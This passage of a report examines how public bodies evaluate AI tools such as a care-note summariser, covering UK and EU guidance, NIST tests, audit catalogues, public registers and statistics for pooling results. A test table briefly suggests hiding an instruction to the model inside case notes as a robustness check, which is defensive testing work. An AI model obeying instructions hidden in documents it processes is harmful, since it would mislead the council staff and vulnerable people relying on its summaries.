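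Some of these objections are weaker for AI. A summarising tool doesn't get tired or lose interest, and if it handles each set of notes separately, the other notes in the test can't affect it. The small number of cases is still a problem. Suppose each council includes the same 20 sets of notes in its test and counts how many summaries are free of serious errors. If both tools have a true rate of 80%, the standard error of the difference between their measured rates is nearly 13 points, so only a very large difference would stand out from chance.

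Shared cases may be more useful for checking the reviewers. Both councils could mark the same 20 finished summaries. If Calderby's reviewers rejected eight and Eastmoor's rejected three, the third council would know that some of the difference in the main results probably came from Calderby's reviewers being stricter.

School testing also offers some evidence of how accurate such links can be. In *Validation Methods for Aggregate-Level Test Scale Linking*, Reardon, Kalogrides and Ho (2021) placed the average results of school districts that had taken different state tests on one scale, and checked the links using districts that also had results on a common test. The standard errors for district averages were generally below 0.2 standard deviations. In an earlier version (2016), they judged the method accurate enough for research on national patterns but not for fine distinctions or rankings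 between districts in different states. Councils with 100 sets of notes each are unlikely to do better. They might identify a tool that was much worse than the rest, but not distinguish 92% from 89%.

The third compromise is to compare profiles instead of totals. A profile would list the tool's results on falls, allergies, medication changes and invented statements separately, so the third council could read the results relevant to its own work. This also avoids arguments over how to weight the criteria. Zhu's study gives the idea modest support. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other eleven, using three factors instead of a single general index reduced the mean squared error by 0.037, on a scale where each benchmark's variance is 1. The advantage held for the methods that predicted best and reversed for others.

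Profiles need more data than totals, because each row rests on fewer cases. They also give readers more chances to find a false difference. If two equally good tools had independent results on twelve rows, and a reader tested each row for a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false difference would be 46%.

### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026, NIST launched a set of common tests called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, outside organisations supply unpublished datasets and a task to perform on each, and developers submit models. NIST runs the models itself and keeps the data private so that nobody can train on it. Each of the three opening tasks asks a model to interpret images:

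| Task | Trials | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny devices that hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in human genomes | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events | 3,000 | Detection cost function, which combines misses and false alarms |

Within one row, AITE should meet most of the conditions for a fair comparison. Every model is tested with the same data, metric and assessor, and NIST (2026) plans to publish measures of uncertainty with the scores. At launch, AITE had results from only one model, so no comparison was possible yet.

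Readers can't compare results in different rows, because a mean squared error and an error rate have no common unit. They also can't safely assume that a model will perform similarly on new data and tasks. NIST's *FAQs* warn against this, although NIST hopes that some generalisation will be possible once there are many more tests. Even then, the tests might not be typical of how people use AI, since NIST will choose early data providers partly by how easily it can add their tests. AITE also scores only a model's answers, not the work of the staff who would check them, so two emergency services could both use the top-ranked model and have very different rates of missed events.

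NIST has separate projects for those questions. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026) introduced a draft four-stage method for organisations to build assessments around their own objectives. NIST's ARIA programme combines tests of the model with red-teaming and, as GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes, field tests with human users. That brings the test closer to real use but produces several kinds of evidence that are hard to put on one scale. After the first ARIA pilot, NIST was still working out how to weight that evidence and carry its uncertainty into a combined result.

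## Public bodies: common guidance and local choices

The third council's job would be easier if someone had told Eastmoor and Calderby how to test the tool. Britain's national guidance leaves most of the choices to the organisation that uses the AI.

Those choices matter more in a council than in most companies. A customer who dislikes a bank's chatbot can change banks, but a man whose allergy is missing from his care record can't ask another council to handle his case. The council won't lose customers over a bad tool, so it may learn of the fault only if he sees the record and complains.

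Public bodies also have to treat people equally and, in many cases, explain their decisions. Yorke notes that UK guidance warns public bodies of possible legal action under equality law, and that the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. That right applies to decisions, whereas a summary only shapes what the decision-maker knows. If the tool's summary leaves out a fall, the social worker could fully and honestly explain a decision based on incomplete facts.

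UK guidance makes the organisation that uses a tool responsible for its outputs, even when it bought the tool from a supplier. But the supplier holds much of the evidence, including the model version and the prompt. Many public bodies also do nearly the same work. For example, 85 local authorities were already using one transcription tool and could in principle have shared a test.

### The UK testing framework

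The Cross-Government Testing Community's 2025 framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, is meant as a common starting point. It lists 21 quality attributes, from fairness and security to how easily staff can maintain the system. It spreads the work over seven phases: planning and design, data preparation, model development, validation, operational readiness, deployment and monitoring. Teams choose from nine modules of tests to suit their system and its risks.

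| Module | What it checks | What Eastmoor might do |
|---|---|---|
| Data and input validation | Whether training and live data are sound, representative and lawful | Feed in notes that mix up two people |
| Functionality | Whether the system does its task correctly | Count omitted falls and allergies |
| Bias and fairness | Whether it treats some groups worse | Swap the gender in the notes and compare summaries |
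| Explainability and transparency | Whether people can trace and understand its outputs | See whether staff can find the note behind each sentence |
| Robustness and adversarial testing | How it behaves under stress or attack | Hide an instruction to the model in the notes |
| Performance and efficiency | Speed, capacity and use of resources | Time it when every team is using it |
| System and integration | Whether it works within the wider service | Check that each summary reaches the right case file |
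| User acceptance and ethical review | Whether staff can use it and oversight bodies can approve it | Have social workers try it on practice cases |
| Continuous monitoring and improvement | Whether it changes after launch | Repeat the test after each update |

Eastmoor would have learned far more from working through this table than it did from counting correct statements, but its results still might not have been comparable with Calderby's. The framework describes itself as "not a checklist or a rigid standard", although it is also meant to help set a minimum baseline for systems that affect the public. It doesn't specify how many cases a team should test, who should mark the answers or what counts as an error. Yorke did find one example of a pass mark, which requires reviewers to judge more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. Calderby could have met that with its own loose definition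 of "acceptable".

The framework also suggests figures to record, but some would be hard to interpret across organisations. One is the share of AI decisions that staff override. According to the framework, a high share may mean that staff don't trust the system or that the model performs badly. A low share is also ambiguous, since staff may have stopped checking.

Two departments that used the framework would use the same names for the qualities they tested, so a reader could see, for example, whether both had tested for bias. To compare how biased their systems were, the departments would also have to agree on the test cases, the reference answers and the scoring rule.

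### The audit offices' catalogue

The UK's National Audit Office, which audits central government, has produced an AI auditing catalogue with its counterparts in Brazil, Finland, Germany, Norway and the Netherlands. The catalogue covers six areas: governance and accountability, data, model development, evaluation before deployment, change control, and monitoring in live use. It turns the risks at each stage of a system's life into a checklist of what auditors expect to find. A helper tool lists the controls for each risk and makes it easier to collect the evidence.

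Common audit questions should make departments easier to compare than the testing framework does, but only on their controls. If auditors ask two departments the same questions about change control, a reader can see which of them retests its system after an update. The reader still doesn't know which system makes fewer mistakes, because a department could have every control on the list and still use a mediocre tool.

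The catalogue's main advantage is that outsiders can apply it, so a department that interprets a vague expectation generously may have to defend that reading to an auditor. This helps less if auditors disagree with one another, and nobody appears to have published a test of whether two auditors using this catalogue reach the same findings.

### Common pass marks

*Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), from the UK government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), describes departments' approaches to assurance as inconsistent, with some imposing too many controls and others too few. It sorts AI services into four risk tiers and proposes minimum numerical results for each.

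| Measure | R1, low | R2, medium | R3, high | R4, critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs on a held-back test set | At least 70% | At least 85% | At least 92% | At least 95%, with a confidence interval |
| Largest gap in accuracy between protected groups | 15 points | 10 points | 5 points | 3 points |
| Unsupported claims | At most 10% | At most 5% | At most 2% | At most 1% |
| Correct refusals of unsafe or out-of-scope requests | At least 80% | At least 90% | At least 95% | At least 98% |

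Departments may set stricter limits but need approval from an AI governance board to set looser ones. CDDO calls the document a reference release, and it is unclear whether departments have to follow it.

Whether Eastmoor's 92% passes still depends on a judgement about which tier applies. CDDO gives summarising meetings that affect decisions as an example of tier R2, where 92% would pass easily, but puts services for vulnerable groups in R4, where it would fail. A tool that summarises the care notes of frail people fits both descriptions. The service owner is accountable for choosing the tier and may well be the person who wants to launch the tool.

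The accuracy measure also counts correct "outputs" without defining the term. Eastmoor's tool scores 92% if an output is a statement, but could score as little as 20% if an output is a whole summary.

A tool below the R3 minimum can also pass by chance, because CDDO asks for a confidence interval only at R4. A tool with a true accuracy of 91% would reach the minimum on a test of 1,000 statements about 15% of the time, even if every statement were independent evidence. A supplier that could retest with fresh samples would probably pass within a few attempts.

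Even so, common minimums would be an improvement. Departments would have to report the same four measures, and a reader could ask what lay behind each. CDDO's rule on updates may be just as useful. When a supplier changes the model, the department should presume it must pause the service until it has tested the new version, and an R4 service must stop. A council can only follow that rule if the supplier tells it about the change, which is another reason to require such notice in the contract.

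### What 37 policy documents ask for

Yorke made the broadest comparison of official requirements, searching 19 documents from UK public bodies and 18 from EU institutions for rules that would reveal variation in a model's answers. Yorke had already shown, in an experiment on parliamentary questions, that those answers can vary considerably while accuracy barely changes.

Yorke included only documents about AI in public services that were current on 26 October 2026 and gave guidance on how organisations should check AI outputs or what they should record or disclose. Drafts and blog posts were excluded. Yorke sorted passages by whether they governed decisions about using AI, its delivery, coordination between organisations, or accountability, then separated rules from resources such as staff and money within each group. AI assistants helped with the sorting, and Yorke checked every entry against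 the original document.

Both sets of documents call for organisations to test AI before use, monitor it, retest it after changes and have people review its outputs when the stakes are high. They mostly leave open what to measure and what result is good enough. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to set their own metrics and thresholds before testing. The UK government's AI Playbook advises public bodies to find objective measures but doesn't prescribe any.

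A guide for public auditors from six audit institutions, including the National Audit Office, recommends running the same prompt several times to check for stability. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently. Neither prescribes a measure of agreement between runs, so two organisations could both check for stability and report results that nobody could compare.

In the experiment, leaving disputed cases out of a test raised accuracy by more than nine points. Yorke found no passage in the guidance that specifically dealt with this effect. A broader duty might still make the practice unlawful or unacceptable, but an organisation that worked through the guidance line by line could easily miss the problem.

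The larger contrast is over who has to act.

| Question | UK documents | EU documents |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the measures and pass mark? | The public body, within its legal duties | The provider |
| What does the user learn about the tool? | The transparency record may leave the model details blank for some off-the-shelf tools | The provider must declare accuracy levels and metrics in its instructions |
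| Who approves it? | The public body, sometimes through a senior or ethics board | The provider assesses many high-risk systems itself; some need outside approval |
| When must use stop? | Guidance covers pausing, but binding rules do not | The deployer must suspend use if it has reason to think there is a risk |
| What follows a failed check? | Documents seldom say | Authorities can order withdrawal; each country decides how far to fine its public bodies |

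The EU approach would suit Eastmoor, which can't see inside the product it bought. It would also spare 85 councils from each asking a supplier for the same figures. But a provider that picks its own metric can pick a flattering one, and two suppliers could both declare "accuracy" and mean different things. The split between provider and user also isn't always clear. A council that builds a service on a bought-in model and runs it under its own name may itself be the provider, and so have all of a provider's testing duties.

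Most of those duties don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment now in force moved the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives the same date in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The rules for a second high-risk group, mainly AI in products that already have their own safety laws, apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). For about another year, public bodies in the EU that buy an Annex III system can't rely on the Act to make the supplier test it.

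Yorke's comparison of EU and UK documents has several limits. The EU documents include a binding law, the AI Act, along with guidelines, opinions and strategies, while the UK documents include no comparable AI law. The study leaves out what individual EU countries tell their own public bodies. Some of the contrast between the EU and UK therefore reflects the different levels of government compared. Only one person judged the coding, so the study has no measure of agreement between judges. The study covers what the documents ask for, and public bodies may do more or less than that.

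To fill the gaps, Yorke proposes a short assurance record for uses of AI where errors could have serious effects. It would contain:

- the intended use, and why errors or changing answers would matter
- the model version and configuration tested
- the cases in the test, and any that the assessors left out
- the overall result, plus individual answers that changed, errors that every configuration shared, and any effect on the conclusions drawn
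- the rule for sending outputs to a human reviewer, the person responsible for the assessment, and what would trigger further action
- anything that nobody tested

The last item may be the most valuable. Eastmoor would have had to write that it hadn't checked for omissions, and any social worker reading that line would have seen the problem. The record also covers exclusions and review rules, which software-readable run records tend to omit. But it is a list of topics for people to write about, with no fixed measures or fields. It would help the third council see how two tests differed, but it wouldn't make the tests more alike. Yorke hasn't tried the record in a public body.

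### Public registers as shared evidence

A public register seems the obvious place to keep such records, and many governments already have one. In *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, Das and Guha (2026) compared 8,368 entries from national and international collections. They reduced the different forms to 23 common fields, then checked which fields each register had and how often public bodies filled them in.

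| | UK | US | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 133 | 3,611 | 1,507 |
| Average completion of the available fields | Over 99% | 54.9% | About 84% |
| Has a field for external evaluation | No | Yes | No |

The completion figures are easy to misread because a register with very few fields can still score 100%. Argentina's register does so with five fields. The US inventory has 21 of the 23 fields, including one for appeals, but agencies leave many of them blank.

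The UK figure of 99% probably describes only the simpler part of the form. Das and Guha recorded no UK fields for risks or appeals, but Yorke describes a UK template that covers how people can seek a review, and Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, found that UK entries disclose impact assessments and measures to reduce risk.

UK coverage has grown quickly. Central government departments must publish entries for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with people directly. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that by the end of 2025 the government had met its target of publishing an entry for every such tool departments had identified by that March. The target didn't include the many public bodies attached to those departments.

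Nobody appears to have counted how many UK entries contain test results. In the entry for its social care tool, Newcastle promises an evaluation but doesn't report one. In 2022, two police forces, Hampshire and Thames Valley, published an entry for a tool to grade the risk of future domestic abuse, before deploying it. They listed its data sources and 46 risk factors, and said an impact assessment would follow. Pi and colleagues found that the forces still hadn't added one by 2025. The entry also didn't mention that the forces had put the tool on hold, which became known only through other sources.

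Nobody in government checks UK entries before publication, and a department that publishes a poor one, or none, faces no formal penalty. In 2022, a House of Lords committee called for regular reviews and some form of penalty. In China, by contrast, companies can't launch a commercial algorithm without registering it. They must give regulators a security self-assessment and, for large models, the test sets they used, but the public sees little more than each algorithm's name, category and purpose.

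The US inventory comes closest to holding evidence, but its field about external evaluation mainly shows whether an outsider has looked at the system. This is less evidence than a score with a date, a version and a description of the cases would provide. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) cites a comparison of five jurisdictions, which found that none had enforceable and comprehensive disclosure standards for public-sector AI.

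Registers also contain little about the staff who work with the systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in Canada's first federal register. Public bodies used 86% of them internally, and the entries included little about staff training, staff judgement or how anyone handled uncertain outputs. Another department would need those details to judge whether a good result would carry over to its own staff.

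No register is a full list, either. A European collection called Public Sector Tech Watch has 135 UK entries and the UK's own register has 133, but Das and Guha could confirm only six systems that appeared in both. Different names and descriptions probably hid some matches, and the two collections have different rules for what to include. Even so, neither list is close to a full count of British public-sector AI.

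For now, registers mainly show who uses which systems. To provide evaluation results, a register would need to link each entry to a dated evaluation, and someone would need to check for promised evaluations that never appeared. Das and Guha suggest giving registers a clearly defined core, with extra modules for matters such as risk and evaluation, which resembles the best design for a rubric.

### Who should choose the tests

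The theory of management-based regulation, which Yorke draws on, supports local discretion. Under this approach, the law requires organisations to control a risk but lets them decide how. This works well when they know more about the task than the regulator does. Social workers, for example, know that leaving a fall out of a care note matters more than misspelling a street name. A national body that set one accuracy test for everything from care notes to parking appeals would probably choose something easy to count.

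Proportionality is another reason not to require every module for every system. The UK framework contrasts an assistant that corrects typing errors with one that diagnoses illness. Putting both through all nine modules would waste money on the first, and staff who have to complete pointless forms learn to complete them without thinking.

However, discretion is only useful to an organisation that can exercise it. In *Scoping an AI assurance regime*, a study for New Zealand's government, Jackson, Dobbie and colleagues reviewed six other governments' approaches and found no common one. They thought it would be hard to build enough expertise, in departments and in the country as a whole, to assess suppliers' products. New Zealand is also too small to police suppliers as the EU plans to. This is a bigger problem for Eastmoor than for a national government. The council could hire an assessor from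 Britain's young assurance market, but it would need some expertise to choose a good one.

Discretion also means that authorities repeat the same work. Suppose each of the 85 authorities with that transcription tool spent ten working days testing it. Together they would spend 850 days and produce 85 results that nobody could combine. One thorough joint test of 100 days, plus two days of checks in each authority, would take 270 days. These figures are invented, but the saving would be large under most assumptions, provided the authorities' cases are similar.

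Lessons from one organisation may also fail to reach others. *Beyond the Questionnaire* (Chakraborty, 2026) examined four frameworks that UK departments commonly encounter, including the AI Act and the AI Playbook. All four covered checks before launch extensively but included too little on how departments should share what they learn afterwards.

Australia is often cited as an example of the burden of fragmentation. In BCG's *Trust Imperative 5.0* (2026), a senior Australian official described 71 "crossover points" at which different teams asked for the same or slightly different information about a project. BCG, a management consultancy, states that it produces this series of reports with Salesforce, a software company. Both have a commercial interest in governments adopting AI faster. The report covers ten countries and rests partly on about 20 interviews, or roughly two per country, which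 BCG describes as illustrative.

The 71 points are still real, but they come from one agency, and the duplication was between its own privacy, finance, ethics and project teams. A national test wouldn't remove any of this duplication and might add another request. The remedy is for the agency to collect each piece of information once. BCG also reports that organisations drop worthwhile projects because approval is too hard, though it doesn't count these projects or show that they would have worked.

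The Australian government's trial of a common assessment form provides better evidence. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations* describes a pilot from September to November 2024, in which staff from 21 agencies volunteered to use an 11-section draft of the form. Staff who rated every risk as low in the third section could stop there.

Nearly two-thirds of survey respondents said the form had helped them find risks that their existing procedures would have missed. Some large agencies complained that parts of it duplicated what they already did, but even they reported finding new risks. The Digital Transformation Agency found governance inconsistent and sometimes incomplete among agencies that already used AI. A shared form seems to have helped with this fragmentation between agencies.

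The pilot has obvious weaknesses. The agency was evaluating its own form, the group was small, and most participants tried it only on simple, low-risk projects. The pilot tested a way of assessing AI, so its figures don't measure how well any AI system performed in use. Nobody checked whether the newly found risks were real, or whether two officials would have found the same ones.

A common form may not make agencies' risk ratings comparable if its central question is too open to interpretation. When the survey asked which sections were difficult, 43% of responses mentioned the risk assessment. Officials had to rate each risk after allowing for any measures to reduce it, so two people could disagree about the danger, the remedy or both. The agency plans to ask about the underlying risk instead and to add more objective criteria.

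Central requirements don't guarantee useful disclosure. Since February 2025, Australian government bodies have had to publish a statement on their use of AI. A year later, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), from the Australian research centre ADM+S, reported that many were hard to find or uninformative.

The Australian evidence therefore supports common questions more than common pass marks. It is consistent with a central body defining terms and deciding what a record must contain (including the model version), how many repeats to run and how to report uncertainty, because local knowledge doesn't improve those decisions. Each council would still decide how many missed medication changes it could accept, because that depends on who checks the summaries and how carefully.

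The councils that use these tools could write a common set of test cases together and share the cost. A single council is too small to write enough social care notes for this, and a government department is too far from the work to write good ones. Each council could still run a local test of its own.

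## Building a cumulative evidence base

Suppose councils do write a common set of test cases, and 40 of them use it over the next three years. They could end up with 40 results and not much more knowledge than they had after the first five. A new assessment builds on earlier ones only if the assessor can find them, tell what they measured and learn whether anyone has since corrected them. That takes five things:

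- Findable records. An assessor can search for a tool and learn that a test took place, even if the case notes behind it are confidential.
- Negative results. The archive includes tools that failed, pilots that councils abandoned and updates that made no difference.
- Common identifiers. Everyone uses the same code for the same product, version and test set. Names alone won't do, since Das and Guha could confirm only six matches between two lists of British public-sector AI.
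- Links to later outcomes. Anyone with access can trace a test result forward to the errors, complaints and harm that followed in live use.
- Corrections. A council that finds a mistake can file a new record, and everyone who relied on the old one hears about it.

The Every Eval Ever repository already keeps corrected records next to the originals, but it holds test scores, not what happened afterwards.

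### Pooling is not averaging

Suppose Eastmoor, Calderby and a larger neighbour, Northwick, each test the same tool on 400 sets of notes and count the summaries with a serious error. Eastmoor finds 16 (4%), Calderby 40 (10%) and Northwick 80 (20%). The plain average is 11.3%.

Statisticians who combine studies often use inverse-variance pooling instead, which gives more weight to more precise results. For an error rate p measured on n cases:

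weight = n / (p(1 − p))

pooled rate = sum of (weight × p) / sum of weights

| Council | Error rate | Standard error | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastmoor | 4% | 0.98 points | 60.0% |
| Calderby | 10% | 1.50 points | 25.6% |
| Northwick | 20% | 2.00 points | 14.4% |

The pooled rate is 7.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.4% to 9.3%. None of the three councils' own results falls inside that interval.

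The weights also favour the best result. All three councils tested the same number of cases, but rates close to zero vary less from sample to sample, so Eastmoor gets 60% of the weight because it found few errors. Another standard method, which pools the logarithms of the odds, gives most weight to Northwick and gives a rate of 13.3%, nearly double the first estimate. The choice of method would hardly matter if the councils' results agreed.

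Analysts can check for this before they pool. They add up each result's squared distance from the pooled rate, multiplied by its weight, and call the total Q. If the councils differed only by chance, Q would be about 2, one less than the number of results. Here it is 54.4. The share of the variation beyond chance is then:

I² = (Q − 2) / Q = (54.4 − 2) / 54.4, or about 96%

I² rises with the number of cases, so it doesn't measure how large the differences are. The same three error rates from 100 cases each would give an I² of 85%.

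A random-effects model treats the councils as a sample from many councils whose true rates differ. It gives an average of 11.2%, with an interval from 2.7% to 19.7%. This result better reflects how little three councils can show, but it doesn't help a fourth council predict its own rate.

Recorded context might. Suppose each council had stored the type of case next to every score:

| Council | Errors in routine reviews | Errors in safeguarding enquiries | All cases |
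|---|---|---|---|
| Eastmoor | 7 of 360 | 9 of 40 | 16 of 400 |
| Calderby | 5 of 240 | 35 of 160 | 40 of 400 |
| Northwick | 1 of 40 | 79 of 360 | 80 of 400 |

The tool now seems to perform about the same everywhere, so it makes sense to pool results within each type of case. The pooled error rates are 2.0% for routine reviews and 22.0% for safeguarding enquiries. A fourth council that expects 30% of its cases to be safeguarding enquiries can estimate its own error rate at about 8%.

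This works only because every council had some cases of each type. If Eastmoor had tested only routine reviews and Northwick only safeguarding enquiries, nobody could have told whether harder cases or stricter reviewers caused the gap. The product version, the definition of a serious error and any editing by staff before the test could also explain it, and three overall rates are too few to tell these explanations apart. An analyst would need these details for each case, or results from many more councils.

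### Results that nobody publishes

An analyst can pool only the results that councils publish. Suppose a tool's true error rate is 10%, many councils test it on 100 cases each, and only those that find a rate of 8% or less publish. The published rates will average about 6.7%. Adding more councils would make this figure look more certain without correcting it.

A public record can be thin even when the law requires one, as in New York City. Since 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and post a summary. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. Because employers decide whether the law covers their tool, the researchers couldn't tell whether the rest were breaking the law or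 not covered by it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) says the law appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

Medicine has had the problem of selective publication for longer and has measured it. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared journal articles with the files of the US drug regulator, the FDA, which had the results of all 74 trials. The FDA judged 38 trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. A doctor who read the journals would have seen positive results for 94% of the published trials, but the FDA judged only 51% of all the trials positive.

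The remedy was to register trials before they began, and from 2005 leading medical journals required this for publication. Registrations at ClinicalTrials.gov, the main US register, rose from 13,153 to 22,714 between May and October that year.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examines large heart-disease trials funded by one US institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Registration is a plausible reason, because researchers who have named their main outcome can't quietly swap it for one with better results. But ordinary treatment had also improved, which makes it harder for a new drug to show an added benefit.

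Some sponsors didn't report results even after registering their trials. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose sponsors were legally required to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov. Only 41% met the one-year deadline, and 64% had reported by the time of the study. The researchers could count the missing results only because the trials were registered.

A council could register an assessment in ten minutes. The entry would give the tool and version, the number and type of cases, the measure, the pass mark and the date results are due. If no results appeared by then, other councils would know whom to contact about them.

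The comparison with medicine fails in several ways. A supplier may change its model twice before the results are out, whereas a drug stays the same molecule. Drug trials are also hard to repeat quickly and in secret, but a supplier can run an AI test 30 times and then register the version that passes. The buyer should therefore register the test, and the supplier shouldn't see the cases beforehand. Medical journals had leverage over researchers, who wanted to publish. Councils don't need publications, so the pressure would have to come from procurement rules or funding. Finally, most drug trials measure patient outcomes, or a proxy for them, whereas a test of summaries measures errors in the text.

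### Secrecy, cost and staff who leave

Even a council that wants to publish may lack the information. In *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance*, Whittaker reports that the UK government found companies withhold information from assessors because of commercial confidentiality and security concerns, or because they don't realise what an auditor needs. They tend to do this when they have no guidance.

Secrecy also limits what outsiders can study. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews audits that look at how the parts of an AI system work together. Nearly three-quarters of the 58 documents included in the review used an internal approach. In one, an audit at the drug company AstraZeneca, outside partners had supplied training data and models, which limited what the auditors could examine. In another, auditors of the hiring company Pymetrics examined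 only one product because they lacked access to the rest.

One remedy is to publish a summary of each test and use tiered disclosure for the rest. A public entry could show that Eastmoor tested version 3.1 in March, what it measured and the overall result. The council has the most bargaining power before it signs, so the contract should settle which details the supplier must provide and what the council may publish. Davis and colleagues point out that regulators in several countries share a single audit programme for medical device makers, with full access to the systems it covers, even though those companies also have trade secrets.

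Staff time is a harder problem because the benefits go to other councils. Suppose Eastmoor takes three days to turn its files into a record that others can use, and the record saves each of ten later councils one day. The eleven councils together save seven days, but Eastmoor loses three. Eastmoor may also attract bad publicity for a fault that other councils have and never looked for. A sensible manager there could easily decide not to produce the record.

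*AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026) argues that reusable evidence would cut costs for both buyers and suppliers, since most operators of essential services buy their AI. This is probably right for the group as a whole, but somebody still has to pay the first council to write up its evaluation. A national body could fund the write-up or make it a condition of a grant. Councils could also agree to share detailed records only with those that deposit their own, though this would exclude small councils that have nothing to deposit and most need the help.

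When staff leave, organisations lose any knowledge that was not written down. In Kim and colleagues' pilot, three successive teams had worked on the housing model, and some knowledge of it had already been lost. *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, from BCS, the professional body for IT, says that no single rule determines who in a British organisation is responsible for AI assurance, and that the work is often spread over risk, technology, legal, compliance and audit teams. The way auditors are trained adds to the risk. techUK's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology launches Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* reports that assurance firms have to train auditors in-house because practical courses are scarce and expensive, so much of what an auditor knows may exist only in that firm.

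The record should therefore be kept with the system, not with the project that was set up to buy it, and a named post should be responsible for keeping it up to date. An easy way to check the record is to ask a new member of staff to rescore ten summaries using it. If they can't, the record is incomplete, and the person who could fill the gap may still work at the council.

### Evidence that expires

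A test of version 3.1 says less about version 3.2, and perhaps nothing about a version built on a different model. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, treat this as a basic property of evidence, which they call temporal validity. Their rule is to take a decision D only if the evidence E supports enough confidence in it:

Conf(D | E) > τ(D)

Here τ is a threshold that the organisation sets in advance, and it is higher when a mistake would do more harm. Eastmoor's confidence in its tool could suddenly fall below τ without any new errors, because the supplier had changed the model and the March test no longer applied to the version staff were using.

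Srivastava and Sah's framework is more a way of framing the decision than a method, since they deliberately leave open how to calculate the confidence and haven't tried the framework in an organisation. But it suggests that a record should state what would make it out of date. A fixed expiry date is easy to administer but usually wrong, because a model can change the day after a test or stay the same for two years. It works better to list the events that would make the record out of date, such as a new model, a new prompt from the supplier, a new group of users or a change in the kind of case.

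After such an event, the council could start with a small retest on stored cases. Even if the new version makes no serious errors on 100 cases that Eastmoor's old version summarised without one, the true rate of new serious errors on such cases could still be as high as about 3%. That might be acceptable for routine reviews but not for safeguarding enquiries, where the council would want to retest many more cases.

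After results expire, the cases, the marking guide and the list of mistakes that reviewers learned to look for are still useful. An archive of old results would also show how often updates cause trouble. If councils had recorded 60 updates and 12 of them had raised the rate of serious errors, a manager would have a reason to pay for a proper retest each time. Nobody can estimate that figure without records of earlier versions.

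### Whether assurance itself works

The claim that about two-thirds of responsible-AI tools show no evidence of working comes from *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* by Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025). They began with 1,313 papers and ended with 226 tools, such as questionnaires, code and detailed guides. Only 36.3% of the tools came with any mention that their creators had checked whether they were usable or effective, which leaves 63.7%, or about 144 tools, with no such mention.

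The standard was low, because a hypothetical case study counted as a check, and so did a test that showed only that people could use the tool, not that it made any system safer. The maturity matrix that several of the same researchers later built would pass because of its two pilots, although they had no artefacts with which to rate outcomes. The share of tools with good evidence that they improve AI systems must therefore be lower than 36.3%, and perhaps much lower.

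Kuehnert and colleagues looked for checks that came with the tool, so later testing by someone else might not count. A tool without evidence may still work well, but the study found that most creators gave buyers no reason to think so. Kuehnert and colleagues worry that people will misuse untested tools and feel falsely assured.

In August 2026, Davis and colleagues found much the same in the narrower field of system integration, which includes how an AI system works with the people, settings and other systems around it. Two aircraft crashes in 2018 and 2019, to which integration failures contributed, prompted their interest. They kept 58 of 4,259 documents, and 38 of those (65.5%) proposed or described an approach without applying an existing method.

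The 58 documents contained more than 28 approaches and 33 different qualities to assess, with an average of seven qualities each. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Their results would be hard to combine, even if every author had published all of them. Some assessments also didn't measure what they named. For example, one audit of systems that classify skin cancers reported only on the models inside those systems.

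The search dates from November 2024, so it misses two years of work in a fast-growing field, and it concentrated on academic databases. Companies may be doing more applied audits than they write up. If so, more auditing takes place than the search found, but others can't learn from the audits that go unreported.

Neither review shows whether systems that pass an assessment go on to do less harm, and hardly any assessments follow a system for long enough to show this. Srivastava and Sah illustrate what is missing with a hypothetical example in which two hospitals use the same diagnostic model and both report 94% accuracy. One hospital introduced the model in a randomised order, recorded every time a clinician overruled it and kept an audit trail. The other let clinicians use it as they liked and has only the accuracy figure. A year later, only the first hospital can say whether the model improved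 diagnosis, because the second didn't collect the data it needs and can't do so retrospectively.

Councils could do the same with the summarising tool. If 20 teams are going to get it over ten months, drawing lots for the order takes almost no extra effort and provides a fair comparison group. Buckley recommends adding AI to existing incident-reporting schemes instead of creating new ones. This would also help, provided each report gives the product and version.

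Testing whether a rating predicts harm would take many systems. If 20% of low-rated systems and 10% of high-rated ones had a serious incident within a year, researchers would need about 200 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. No council has 400 AI systems, and neither do most countries' assurance firms. The need to pool records to answer the question is probably the best argument for a shared archive.

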